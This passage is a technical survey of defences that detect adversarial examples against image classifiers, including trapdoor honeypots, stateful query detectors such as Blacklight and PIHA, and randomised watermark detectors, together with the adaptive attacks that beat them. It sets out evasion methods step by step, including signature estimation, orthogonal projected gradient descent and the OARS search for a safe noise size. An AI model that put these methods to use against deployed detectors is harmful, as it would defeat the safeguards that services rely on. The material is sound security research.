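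For example, suppose g_c = (3, 1) and g_d = (2, 0), so moving right raises the detector's score. Their dot product is 6 and ‖g_d‖² is 4, so the attack subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) from g_c and steps in the direction (0, 1). A small step in this direction raises the classifier's loss but leaves the detector's score unchanged. With the printed denominator, the direction would be about (1.1, 1), which also raises the detector's score.

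The alternating attack reduced the AUC to 2 per cent. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the detector caught none of the attack images.

Neither attack uses the threshold τ. Carlini fixes the distortion limit in advance and uses whatever is left of it to lower the score, so hiding τ doesn't interfere with the search.

The work took about two and a half hours, and Carlini published a recording of it as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). The AUC had fallen to 40 per cent after 72 minutes, 25 per cent after 116 minutes and 1.7 per cent by the end.

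### Estimating the signature

These two attacks used the real signature S, which the defender is supposed to keep secret. But the defence works only if ordinary adversarial examples have activations similar to S, and anyone with the classifier can make ordinary adversarial examples. Carlini therefore estimates the signature by averaging their activations:

Ŝ = average of h(A(x)) over many images x

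where A(x) is the result of an ordinary attack on x. The attacker then runs the alternating attack with Ŝ in place of S. Since each protected class has its own signature, the attacker needs a separate average for each target class.

Averaging can give a good estimate of the signature S even if no single image matches it closely. Suppose each adversarial example's activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with S. The part of each vector perpendicular to S then has length 0.6. If those parts point in independent random directions, their average over 100 examples has a length of about 0.06, and the cosine similarity between Ŝ and S rises to about 0.997. The length of Ŝ doesn't matter, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

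In practice, the remaining parts are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, adversarial images aimed at the dog class may share some ordinary dog features, and averaging would keep these in Ŝ. The attack would then also push the image away from those features, which might waste some distortion.

Carlini states that the defence is broken under these conditions too, which is plausible given how well the detector caught ordinary attacks. But the note gives no separate figures for the attack with the estimated signature Ŝ, so we don't know how much accuracy the attacker loses by using it.

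The attacker can make the estimate without querying the detector, so the defender would see nothing unusual during this preparation. Replacing a leaked trapdoor wouldn't help for long, because an attacker with the new classifier could repeat the procedure. A weaker trapdoor would be harder to estimate, but it would also catch fewer ordinary attacks.

Carlini also argues more generally that if an attacker can make two adversarial versions of an image whose activations are at right angles to each other, and submits one at random, the detector cannot catch more than half of such images. With a single signature, this holds only if τ is at least 0.71. A signature halfway between the two directions has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each, so a detector with a lower threshold could catch both versions. A defender could also catch both by storing several signatures for the same class.

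### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues changed the defence before their paper appeared. In the final version, they acknowledge that Carlini's kind of attack weakens trapdoors, and they propose using several trapdoors per class and comparing a random selection of neurons. Earlier experiments had shown that the choice of neurons is flexible. In the traffic-sign network, about 900 neurons from any layer after the first two were enough to catch more than 96 per cent of attacks.

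The attacker then has to avoid a match in many possible sets of neurons, across several layers. If the defender draws a new set for each input, the attacker has no fixed score to aim at. However, attackers got past the noise in the logit test by averaging over many draws. Shan and colleagues describe their results for the amended version as preliminary. Carlini did not test it and left open whether a stronger attack would succeed.

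In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested a version with some of this randomness. Their detector ignored the same randomly chosen neurons when it computed the signatures and when it checked inputs. They describe comparing activations from a single layer, so they probably did not test the full amended defence. The random selection of neurons is an optional setting in the code that Shan published with *Gotta Catch 'Em All*.

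Against this version, the fast gradient sign method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6 per cent, but the detector separated the attack images from natural ones with an AUC of 99.4 per cent. The adaptive attack, however, succeeded every time at a 5 per cent false positive rate, even within an L∞ limit of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. Bryniarski and colleagues had converted the model to different software, so they sent their images to the defence's designers, who confirmed that the images evaded detection.

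An attacker can also avoid the trapdoor without estimating the signature. *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, by He, Zhu and colleagues, describes an attack that gives the altered image activations like those of natural images in the target class. It moves the activations towards the average for those natural images and away from those of adversarial examples made earlier to query the detector. A constraint also keeps the activations within the normal range for the class. The attack resembles logit mimicry but also uses feedback from the detector. The paper reports that it evades several configurations and variants of the honeypot defence.

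A defence called DARCY applies the honeypot idea to text. It plants several trapdoors to catch universal adversarial triggers, which are phrases that make a text classifier give a particular answer to any input they are added to. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) evades it with triggers that also match the features of harmless text.

### Selective and orthogonal attacks on other detectors

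Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, turned the alternating attack into a general method. It avoids what they call perturbation waste, where an attack satisfies one condition by more than necessary while the other remains unmet. Tuning the weight λ doesn't always prevent this, because the best value at the start of the search may be wrong by the end.

They tested two versions of the attack. Selective projected gradient descent follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the target label, then follows the detector's gradient as long as the image keeps that label. Orthogonal projected gradient descent also switches between the two gradients, but removes from each step the part parallel to the other gradient. Carlini's earlier attack removed this part only from the classifier steps.

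Besides the honeypot, they attacked three detectors:

- Dense Layer Analysis is a network trained to recognise adversarial examples from the classifier's activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that applies a wavelet transform to the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, using a set of features called SPAM. Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in images.

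The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and also passed the detector. The steganalysis test used ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attack | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 8/255, 5% false positives | Limit 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
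| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 83.0% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Steganalysis | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

By comparison, Bryniarski and colleagues put the success of the attacks in the original evaluations at between 2 and 13 per cent. At the usual limit and a 5 per cent false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. (They also state that it beat the honeypot more than 99.9 per cent of the time at a 50 per cent false positive rate, but their table gives 93 and 92 per cent.)

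The columns for 50 per cent false positives show how often an attack reached the median score of natural images, the target that Carlini and Wagner used against kernel density. The orthogonal attack usually reached the median within the smaller limit on the honeypot. It did so only about half the time on the steganalysis detector, because it often failed to lower the score below that of the original image.

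The selective attack sometimes works better than the orthogonal attack. With the smaller limit, it beat Dense Layer Analysis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the orthogonal attack. This may be because the orthogonal attack's projection removes the shared part of the two gradients even when a step in that direction would help fool both the classifier and the detector.

The attacker in these tests had perfect knowledge, but neither attack uses τ to choose its steps. The results therefore apply to detectors that hide only their thresholds, but not directly to those that hide their weights. The steganalysis result is also narrower because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. Their experiment tests whether the SPAM features can reliably reveal adversarial examples, but not how well the original ensemble would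 resist the attack.

Other researchers have since used the orthogonal attack to test new detectors, although Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using it without considering whether it suits the defence. Yun and colleagues ran it with full knowledge of their 2025 detector and also tried a weighted attack with three values of λ. Under the weighted attack, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21 to 23 per cent at a 5 per cent false positive rate.

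## Detectors that watch for similar queries

In most of the earlier cases, the attacker had the classifier or could train a copy of it. Someone attacking an online service may only be able to submit images and read the answers. Such an attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each image on its own. Its detector is stateful, meaning it keeps a record of past queries and compares each new one with them.

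A stateful detector also has a threshold, but the attacker can't pass it by aiming for the median of natural inputs, because natural queries are far apart and an attack needs queries that are close together. The attacker therefore has to find out how close queries can be, and can do so by watching which ones the detector rejects.

### Why attacks need similar queries

The NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient at an image x from noisy copies of it:

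g = (1/(nσ)) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ, summed over n random directions uᵢ

Here L is the classifier's loss, which the attacker computes from the class probabilities that the service returns, and σ is the size of the noise. Directions that raise the loss get more weight. The sum estimates the slope at x when σ is small, but a large σ makes it average over a wide area, so it may point in the wrong direction.

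Other attacks, such as HopSkipJump (HSJA), need only the model's predicted label. HSJA starts from an image of the target class and uses binary search to find where the label changes on the line between that image and the original. It then samples points around this boundary to choose its next direction. Each step of the binary search halves the distance between successive queries, so the queries soon become almost identical.

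### Three stateful detectors

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a separate query history for each user account. A trained network turns every image into a short list of features that changes little when someone rotates or shifts the image slightly. The detector computes the mean distance from a new query to its k nearest neighbours in the account's history, and flags the query if that distance is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the training images if users submitted them in random order. After a query is flagged, the service bans the account either at once or after a random number of further queries, a delay that keeps the attacker from learning which query triggered the ban.

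An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare each query with those of all users and reject it if it is too similar to an earlier one. Blacklight works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values into bins 50 units wide, on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Slide a window along the rounded values, 20 at a time for small images, and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes.
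3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares too many hashes with a stored one.

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a different fingerprint. Its detector blurs the image, keeps only the hue, sums the values in each block of 7 × 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

The table gives the default thresholds listed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023). All three are distances, so a higher threshold is stricter.

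| Detector | Distance | Default threshold | Queries compared | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mean distance to the 50 nearest queries | 1.44 | Same account | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Share of hashes that differ from the closest match | 0.5 | All accounts | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Difference from the closest fingerprint | 0.05 | All accounts | Rejects the query |

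Blacklight looked very strong at first. In its designers' tests, it detected four of five attacks within two to six queries, and the fifth within 40 on average. Attackers who continued after their first rejection never succeeded. Li and colleagues also argued that knowing the algorithm doesn't help an attacker avoid a match, because nobody can reverse the hashes.

One of their tests simulated attackers who learn the exact gradient from every query and so need very few queries. Blacklight caught all the attacks that imitated Carlini and Wagner's method, but only 81 per cent of those that imitated PGD. PGD's steps are often larger, so its queries probably looked less alike.

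None of these detectors can stop a transfer attack, because the attacker prepares it offline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their detector with a defence against transfer.

### Finding a safe distance

Chen and colleagues had already tried to evade their own detector with query blinding, in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms each query before sending it. Blinding rarely works because a transformation large enough to avoid a match also changes the classifier's answer.

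Feng and colleagues realised that the rejections themselves tell the attacker how large a change has to be. Their method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), modifies existing attacks. For the noise in a gradient estimate, it works like this:

1. Choose a lowest and a highest noise size.
2. Add noise of the size halfway between them to 20 copies of the image, submit the copies and count the rejections.
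3. If the service rejects more than a tolerated share, make this size the new lower limit. Otherwise, make it the new upper limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all, and keep the final upper limit.
5. Run the attack with noise of this size. Whenever the service rejects a query, draw a new one.

For NES on ImageNet, the search starts with the range 0.01 to 0.5 and tolerates one rejection in 20. Suppose the service rejects only noise below 0.04. The search tries 0.255, 0.133, 0.071 and 0.041, all of which pass. It then tries 0.025, which fails, and continues between 0.025 and 0.041.

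Ten rounds of 20 queries, 200 in total, shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, to about 0.0005. Trying 1,024 evenly spaced sizes would take over 20,000 queries. Twenty queries give only a rough estimate of the rejection rate, but that is enough. A size that the service rejects 20 per cent of the time will pass the test only about 7 per cent of the time. If it does pass, the attacker needs an average of only 1.25 draws for each accepted query.

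OARS applies the same idea to two other parts of an attack. It looks for the smallest step that the service accepts when the attack moves to a new image, and it stops HSJA's binary search along a line before successive queries get too close.

The search finds a noise size in pixels. This does not reveal the threshold τ, which in Blacklight is a share of hashes. The safe size depends on τ, the fingerprint, the image and the queries already stored. An attacker who knew how the detector computes distances could use the accepted and rejected queries to bracket τ, but the attack works without knowing τ. Feng and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one.

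The one-way hashes don't help here either, because the attacker never tries to reverse them. Blacklight's fingerprint is easy to disturb. Each hash covers 20 values and changes if any of them moves into another bin, so half of the hashes change when about 3.4 per cent of the values move. If values are spread evenly within their bins, noise with a standard deviation of about 2 on the 0–255 scale is enough to move that many.

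The attacker has to choose the starting range. Feng and colleagues chose it by watching the attack on one or two images, which took about 1,000 queries for each dataset.

### How well it worked

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 images each, with a budget of 100,000 queries per image. When Blacklight defended a CIFAR-10 classifier, OARS raised the success rate of the NES attack from 0 to 99 per cent. The adapted attack took about 1,540 queries on average, compared with about 900 on an undefended classifier. Commercial services charged roughly $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the detector added less than a dollar to the average cost of an attack.

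The table shows success rates with OARS and, in brackets, the mean number of queries. NES and the Square attack use class probabilities, and the other four use only labels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | CIFAR-10, PIHA | ImageNet, Blacklight | ImageNet, PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% (1,540) | 83% (1,646) | 100% (10,551) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square | 93% (218) | 99% (191) | 84% (173) | 87% (203) |
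| HSJA | 82% (1,615) | 76% (2,811) | 50% (27,620) | 91% (29,998) |
| QEBA | 98% (1,294) | 95% (1,384) | 50% (37,924) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | 81% (145) | 67% (155) | 93% (1,006) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary | 98% (3,302) | 90% (915) | 38% (4,262) | 46% (1,278) |

Without OARS, all these attacks failed against Blacklight. That baseline is a little harsh because it ended each attack at the first rejection. A fairer baseline lets attacks redraw rejected queries but not search for a safe size. On CIFAR-10 with Blacklight, NES, HSJA and QEBA still had a 0 per cent success rate with redrawing alone, so they needed the search. SurFree, which tries random directions instead of estimating a gradient, reached 79 per cent with redrawing alone, and the search added only two points.

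Some attacks did poorly against Blacklight on ImageNet. The Boundary attack succeeded on only 38 per cent of images, while HSJA and QEBA reached 50 per cent and needed tens of thousands of queries. The query counts leave out failed attacks, so they understate how many queries the less reliable attacks need. But an attacker can choose which attack to use, and SurFree succeeded on 93 per cent of images using labels alone, although it accepts any wrong label, while HSJA and QEBA had to produce a particular one.

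An attack counts as successful when the service accepts an altered image and misclassifies it. Reusing that image is harder because an exact copy would match the stored query. The attacker might have to wait until the service clears its stored queries, which Li and colleagues suggest doing every day or two.

Against the per-account detector, the attacker doesn't need OARS. Because the detector averages over 50 neighbours, each account can send about 50 similar queries before the service bans it. The ordinary Square attack needed two accounts on average, SurFree three and HSJA 21. These numbers include the accounts used to test which type of detector the service runs. For this test, the attacker submits one image repeatedly until the service reacts, then submits it from a second account. If the service reacts again, it must be comparing queries across accounts.

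### Stricter settings

Blacklight's threshold of 0.5 rejects a query that shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with an earlier one. Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, which rejects a query that shares more than 15. On about a million small images, the false positive rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time, because the search found larger distances to use.

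Other changes helped even less. With different window and bin sizes, adjusted to keep the false positive rate at 0.2 per cent, every attack still succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, the six attacks succeeded between 63 and 95 per cent of the time. The search treats the pair as one detector and finds a distance at which neither flags the attack.

### Detection against false positives

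Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, asked how much a stricter detector could achieve in principle. Their first theorem concerns a simplified detector that rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one. Natural images lie near separate grid points, and the attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation β. If the false positive rate is α, the detection rate D satisfies

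D ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))ᵈ (1 − α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem is correct, but for images this bound is practically 1 at any realistic noise size and so says nothing. The power d belongs elsewhere. A noisy copy escapes if any one of its values leaves its cell, which has probability 1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)ᵈ. Putting this into the same proof gives a much tighter bound:

D ≤ 1 − (1 − (2Φ(1/(2β)) − 1)ᵈ)(1 − α)

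In this model, a modest increase in noise can make the detector almost useless. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and α = 1 per cent, the detection rate can be as high as 99.8 per cent when the noise is a tenth of a cell wide, but at most about 8 per cent when it is 0.15 of a cell wide.

The second theorem covers a wider class of detectors, which flag a query when its features lie within τ of an earlier query's. It assumes that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images. Let M be the mean distance between two natural images. The proof takes two steps:

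1. A low false positive rate limits τ. If τ were very large, most pairs of natural images would match, so τ can be at most K_U · M / (1 − α).
2. The detector can catch a noisy copy only if the noise δ has a length of at most τ/K_L.

Together these give

D ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α) )

The bound falls as the attacker adds noise and rises with the false positive rate, but it is too loose to limit a real detector. Since K_U/K_L is at least 1, the bound drops well below 1 only when the noise is longer than the average distance between two natural images. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer et al., 2023) reports a mean distance of about 20 between CIFAR-10 images from different classes. Noise of that length has a standard deviation of 0.36 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would obscure the image. Blacklight's hashes also violate the theorem's assumption, because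 the smallest change to a pixel can replace a hash entirely.

The experiments are better evidence of the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and measured false positives on up to a million images. At every noise size, thresholds that caught more attack queries also flagged more natural ones, and the trade-off worsened as the noise grew. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

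### Checking the order of the answers

One way to escape this trade-off is to use a second kind of evidence. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, first collect similar queries with a stricter version of Blacklight's test that uses wider bins and secret random rounding. They then examine the classifier's probabilities for these queries in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift, whereas those for similar but innocent images should not. Once the system has at least 15 similar queries, it applies a standard test for correlation over time.

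In a test on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' system raised far fewer false alarms than Blacklight. The test used 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, 100 of which were made up of stills from video cameras. Both systems flagged every attack. Lee and colleagues' system flagged none of the harmless sequences, while Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills.

They also say that the system withstands OARS, which in their account succeeds only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its point. Their results show no successes at all in 50,000 queries, on 20 images from each dataset. This is weaker support than it seems, for several reasons:

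- On CIFAR-10, their version of OARS also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82 per cent of images with HSJA and 98 per cent with the Boundary attack. The zero for the new detector therefore says little. The ImageNet result is more informative, because there the two attacks beat Blacklight on 35 and 55 per cent of images.
- With 20 images, a true success rate as high as 14 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in 20.
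- The noise needed to pass was not extreme. For HSJA on CIFAR-10 it was uniform between −13.7 and 13.7 on the 0–255 scale, about twice as much as for Blacklight. That is an L2 length of about 1.7. Feng and colleagues searched between 1 and 2 on the same dataset, so if the two teams' scales match, their attack already worked with noise of this size.

The noise in a query also doesn't have to add to the distortion of the final image, because the attacker uses noisy queries to choose a direction.

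Lee and colleagues ran OARS against the similarity test alone. In the full system, an attacker who passes either test evades detection, and the second test may be easier to pass. One group of harmless sequences consisted of independent noisy copies of a single image, which is exactly what NES submits to estimate a gradient, but Lee and colleagues did not test NES.

### Misleading answers instead of rejections

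OARS needs to know which queries the service rejected. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues remove this signal. When their detector suspects a query, the service returns the classifier's second choice as if it were a normal answer. The attacker can't easily tell whether the label really changed. (Feng and colleagues had considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, but noted that the service might then mislabel an unaltered image.)

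The detector flags a query as an attack if its features lie within a certain radius of those of the last query it flagged. The system adjusts this radius as it runs, using reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that worked well. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train the attacker to control the attack's settings and any transformations of the query. The detector and attacker learn by playing against each other.

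The table gives attack success rates on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Each attack could make up to 5,000 queries and counted as successful if its L2 distortion was below 3, a generous limit for CIFAR-10. None of the defences revealed which queries it rejected. BAGS is a label-only attack that searches at random, with some built-in guesses about which directions are good.

| Attack | Defence | HSJA | BAGS |
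|---|---|---|---|
| OARS | Blacklight | 50% | 1% |
| Trained attacker | Blacklight | 78% | 98% |
| OARS | Trained defence | 50% | 0% |
| OARS | Defence retrained against OARS | 5% | 0% |

Hiding the rejections didn't protect Blacklight, since an attacker who learned from the labels alone did better than OARS. The trained defence held up well against OARS only after its designers retrained it on that attack. Whichever side trained last generally had the advantage. When both sides learned at the same time, HSJA's success rate ranged from 1 to 23 per cent, depending on the training settings.

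Misleading answers also harm users whose normal queries trigger the detector, because they get a wrong label without any warning. In these tests, accuracy on normal queries fell by less than half a percentage point, but those queries were unrelated images with some added noise. A user who submits similar frames from a video might get wrong labels much more often.

### Scrambled scores

A service can also hide information by altering the probabilities it returns. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) keeps the label correct but changes the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Attacks such as Square try to reduce this gap until the label changes.

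The defence divides the possible margins into intervals, 6 units long by default. Each interval contains many narrow bands, which alternate between lowering and raising the reported margin as the true margin falls. With the default settings, true margins of 7.4, 7.0 and 6.9 are reported as 7.38, 8.5 and 7.53, so an attacker making steady progress sees the margin rise and then fall.

An earlier defence used a smooth wave instead of bands. Fu and colleagues got past it by alternating between lowering and raising the reported margin, which cut one network's accuracy under attack from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent. The new defence resists this tactic. It also kept a standard ImageNet network's accuracy at 72.3 per cent under the ordinary Square attack, compared with 1.6 per cent without a defence.

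The most effective of their adaptive attacks sometimes takes a step that worsens its score to escape a dead end. It reduced the defended network's accuracy to 60.9 per cent. But it only reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 58.1 per cent, so it is a weak attack in general, and stronger attacks on the defence probably exist.

Scrambling the scores doesn't affect OARS's search for a safe distance, which uses only rejections. It could still disrupt NES and Square afterwards, because both rely on the scores. Fu and colleagues say the defence doesn't affect attacks that use only labels, so an attacker can switch to one. These attacks often need more queries, which gives a stateful detector more chances to detect them.

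Label-only attacks are also getting harder to detect. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a new one against Blacklight and counted any detection as a failure. Blacklight detected nearly all the competing attacks every time and the best of them 95 per cent of the time, but it detected the new attack much less often.

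## Detectors that randomise their decisions

Attacks like OARS can search for a safe distance because a stateful detector responds consistently. A detector that draws new random numbers for every query has no fixed boundary for the attacker to find. Designers of digital watermarks tried this in the late 1990s, after attackers had learned to search for the boundaries of watermark detectors.

### Searching for a watermark detector's boundary

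A digital watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, film or recording. A video recorder, for example, might refuse to copy a film that contains one. In a simple scheme, the pattern w adds 1 to some pixels and subtracts 1 from others. The detector measures how well an image q matches the pattern,

y = Σ w(n) · q(n), summed over all pixels n

and reports a watermark if y exceeds a threshold. A pirate wants a nearly identical copy whose y falls below it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, point out that evading a classifier is the same optimisation problem, and that the two research fields had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing.

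The patent *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* describes an attack that needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers:

1. Lower the contrast of a watermarked image, or turn more and more of its pixels grey, until the detector stops finding the watermark. The image is now close to the boundary. It doesn't matter what it looks like.
2. Change one pixel until the detector finds the watermark again. The direction of the change shows whether the watermark raised or lowered that pixel. Do this for every pixel.
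3. Combine the results into an estimate of w.
4. Subtract just enough of the estimate from the original watermarked image to make the detector miss the watermark.

The pirate can measure the boundary more precisely by running a binary search along a line that crosses it. El Choubassi and Moulin note in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* that K queries shrink a search interval of width A to 2⁻ᴷA. Mansour and Tewfik state in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries* that, if the detector computes a simple sum like y, N boundary points are enough to determine the whole boundary for an image with N pixels. A 128 × 128 image would need 16,384 points, or about 164,000 queries at ten per point, which is feasible for someone who owns the player.

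### Random answers near the boundary

The patent's defence replaces the single threshold with a band between two values, y₁ and y₂. (Mansour and Tewfik credit this idea to Linnartz and van Dijk, who published it in 1998.) The detector always reports a watermark above y₂ and never below y₁. In between, it answers at random, and the probability of "watermark found" rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

P(found) = ½ − ½ cos( π (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁) )

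A constant probability of one half would work less well, because the pirate would know from the first "not found" that y had just entered the band.

The pirate can still submit one image many times. If the detector finds the watermark in 90 of 100 tries, y must be near the upper end of the band. The patent's detector therefore computes the random number from the image, so the same image always gets the same answer. This makes exact repeats useless, but a pirate could probably get round it by submitting 100 copies that each differ in a few pixels. These copies would have almost the same y but different random numbers.

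Mansour and Tewfik say the band of random decisions makes the attacker's search take orders of magnitude more work, but that the work still grows only in proportion to the size of the signal. They prefer a secret, jagged boundary with no randomness. Quiring and colleagues doubt that such boundaries will stop attacks in the long run, because an attacker may only need to approximate them.

Venkatesan and Jakubowski described another design in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005). The detector secretly chooses several random subsets of the data, tests each for the watermark and takes the median result. El Choubassi and Moulin reported a successful attack on randomised detectors in *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors* (2007).

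Random answers do less harm if the detector gives them only for images that honest users never submit. Attacks often start their search for the decision boundary from a greyed-out or badly distorted image. Quiring and colleagues therefore built a detector that answers at random when an image is too far from any normal variation of the original, such as a compressed or brightened copy. They tested it against a leading boundary attack on 50 images. With a suitable distance limit, the attack failed to remove the watermark and substantially reduced the images' quality. With a looser limit, the attack worked again, so an attacker who kept every query close to a normal image might also succeed.

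A newer approach puts the randomness in the image instead of the detector's answer. Some image generators hide a watermark in their random starting numbers, and one defence scrambles these numbers with a fixed secret transformation to hide the detector's boundary. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, show that the detector's answers can leak this secret. The attacker adds random noise to a watermarked sample many times, keeps the noise that removed the watermark and finds which directions are most common in it. For d starting numbers, this takes roughly d² queries or more. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 16,384 starting numbers, so the attack would need about 270 million queries or more and is not yet practical at full size.

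Lee and Chang's remedy adds a new transformation for each image, and the detector recovers that transformation with a long-term key. They prove that an efficient attacker then does at most negligibly better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large. The proof covers attackers who send all their queries in one batch, before they see the image they want to attack. It also depends on the defender having made the image, but a detector of adversarial examples receives images from strangers and can't hide a secret in them beforehand.

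### A secret subset of features

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, randomise the features a detector uses. Their detectors check whether someone has processed a photograph with a median filter, which smooths it, or with adaptive histogram equalisation, which evens out its contrast. The defender picks k of the n available features at random and trains the detector on them. This subset acts as a secret key and stays the same for every decision. The attacker knows everything else, including the training images, but can't query the detector.

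Using fewer features reduces accuracy. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution with mean u for processed images and −u for originals, and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. The best detector makes errors with probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u). With only k of the n features, z falls to √η · z, where η is less than 1. If the features are independent and equally informative, η = k/n.

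The attacker aims at a detector that uses all n features and moves the image's features straight across its boundary. A strength of α = 1 stops on the boundary, and α = 2 goes as far again on the other side. For independent features with equal variance, the detector with the secret subset misses the attack with probability Φ(−z′), where

z′ = z · η(1 − α) / √( η + α²η² − 2αη² )

The table applies these formulas with z = 4.

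| Features used | Missed without an attack | Missed at α = 1.2 | Missed at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.003% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| A random quarter | 2.3% | 68% | 98% |

Using a secret subset of features stops about a third of the weaker attacks but almost none of the stronger ones. It helps more when the features are correlated, as real ones usually are, because the best direction for attacking the full detector is then the wrong one for attacking the subset, and moving further in that direction achieves less. In simulations with small subsets, the best directions for attacking the full detector and the subset were almost at right angles.

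The experiments used 686 features, with 1,400 photographs for training and 600 for testing. The full detectors made no errors on unattacked images, but the attack succeeded against them every time. With k = 20, attacks that changed the pixels succeeded 36 to 55 per cent of the time against the contrast detector and 29 to 59 per cent against a median-filter detector. Without an attack, the contrast detector missed 1.3 per cent of processed images and the median-filter detector missed none, and both had false-alarm rates near zero.

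Chen, Tondi and colleagues report that randomising the detector cut the attack's success rate from nearly 1 to less than 0.4, but that result covers only the weakest attack setting, where the attack stopped at the full detector's boundary. Pushing images further past the boundary increased the distortion by about a third, judging by their image-quality figures. The typical pixel still changed by less than one level on the 0–255 scale, so an attacker would have little reason to stop at the boundary.

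They also tried an attacker who trained 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets of the right size and attacked their average. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, though somewhat worse for median filtering, and using more detectors improved the attack. They left other strategies to future work.

An attacker who could query the detector might learn the fixed subset. The detector could prevent this by drawing a new subset for every decision, as the amended honeypot could do with its neurons, but the attacker would then get a new chance with each submission. If every attacked image had a 36 per cent chance of passing on each try, 89 per cent would pass at least once in five tries.

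### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues proposed a randomised detector in the same paper as their kernel density detector. It uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Designers normally use dropout only in training, but this detector leaves it on and runs the network L times on the same input, choosing new units at random each time. A natural image should get the same label every time, while an adversarial example may not.

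Let F_r(x) be the list of class probabilities from run r. The score is

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σ F_r(x) ‖², with both sums over the L runs

U(x) is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. It is zero if all the runs agree. The detector rejects x if U(x) > τ.

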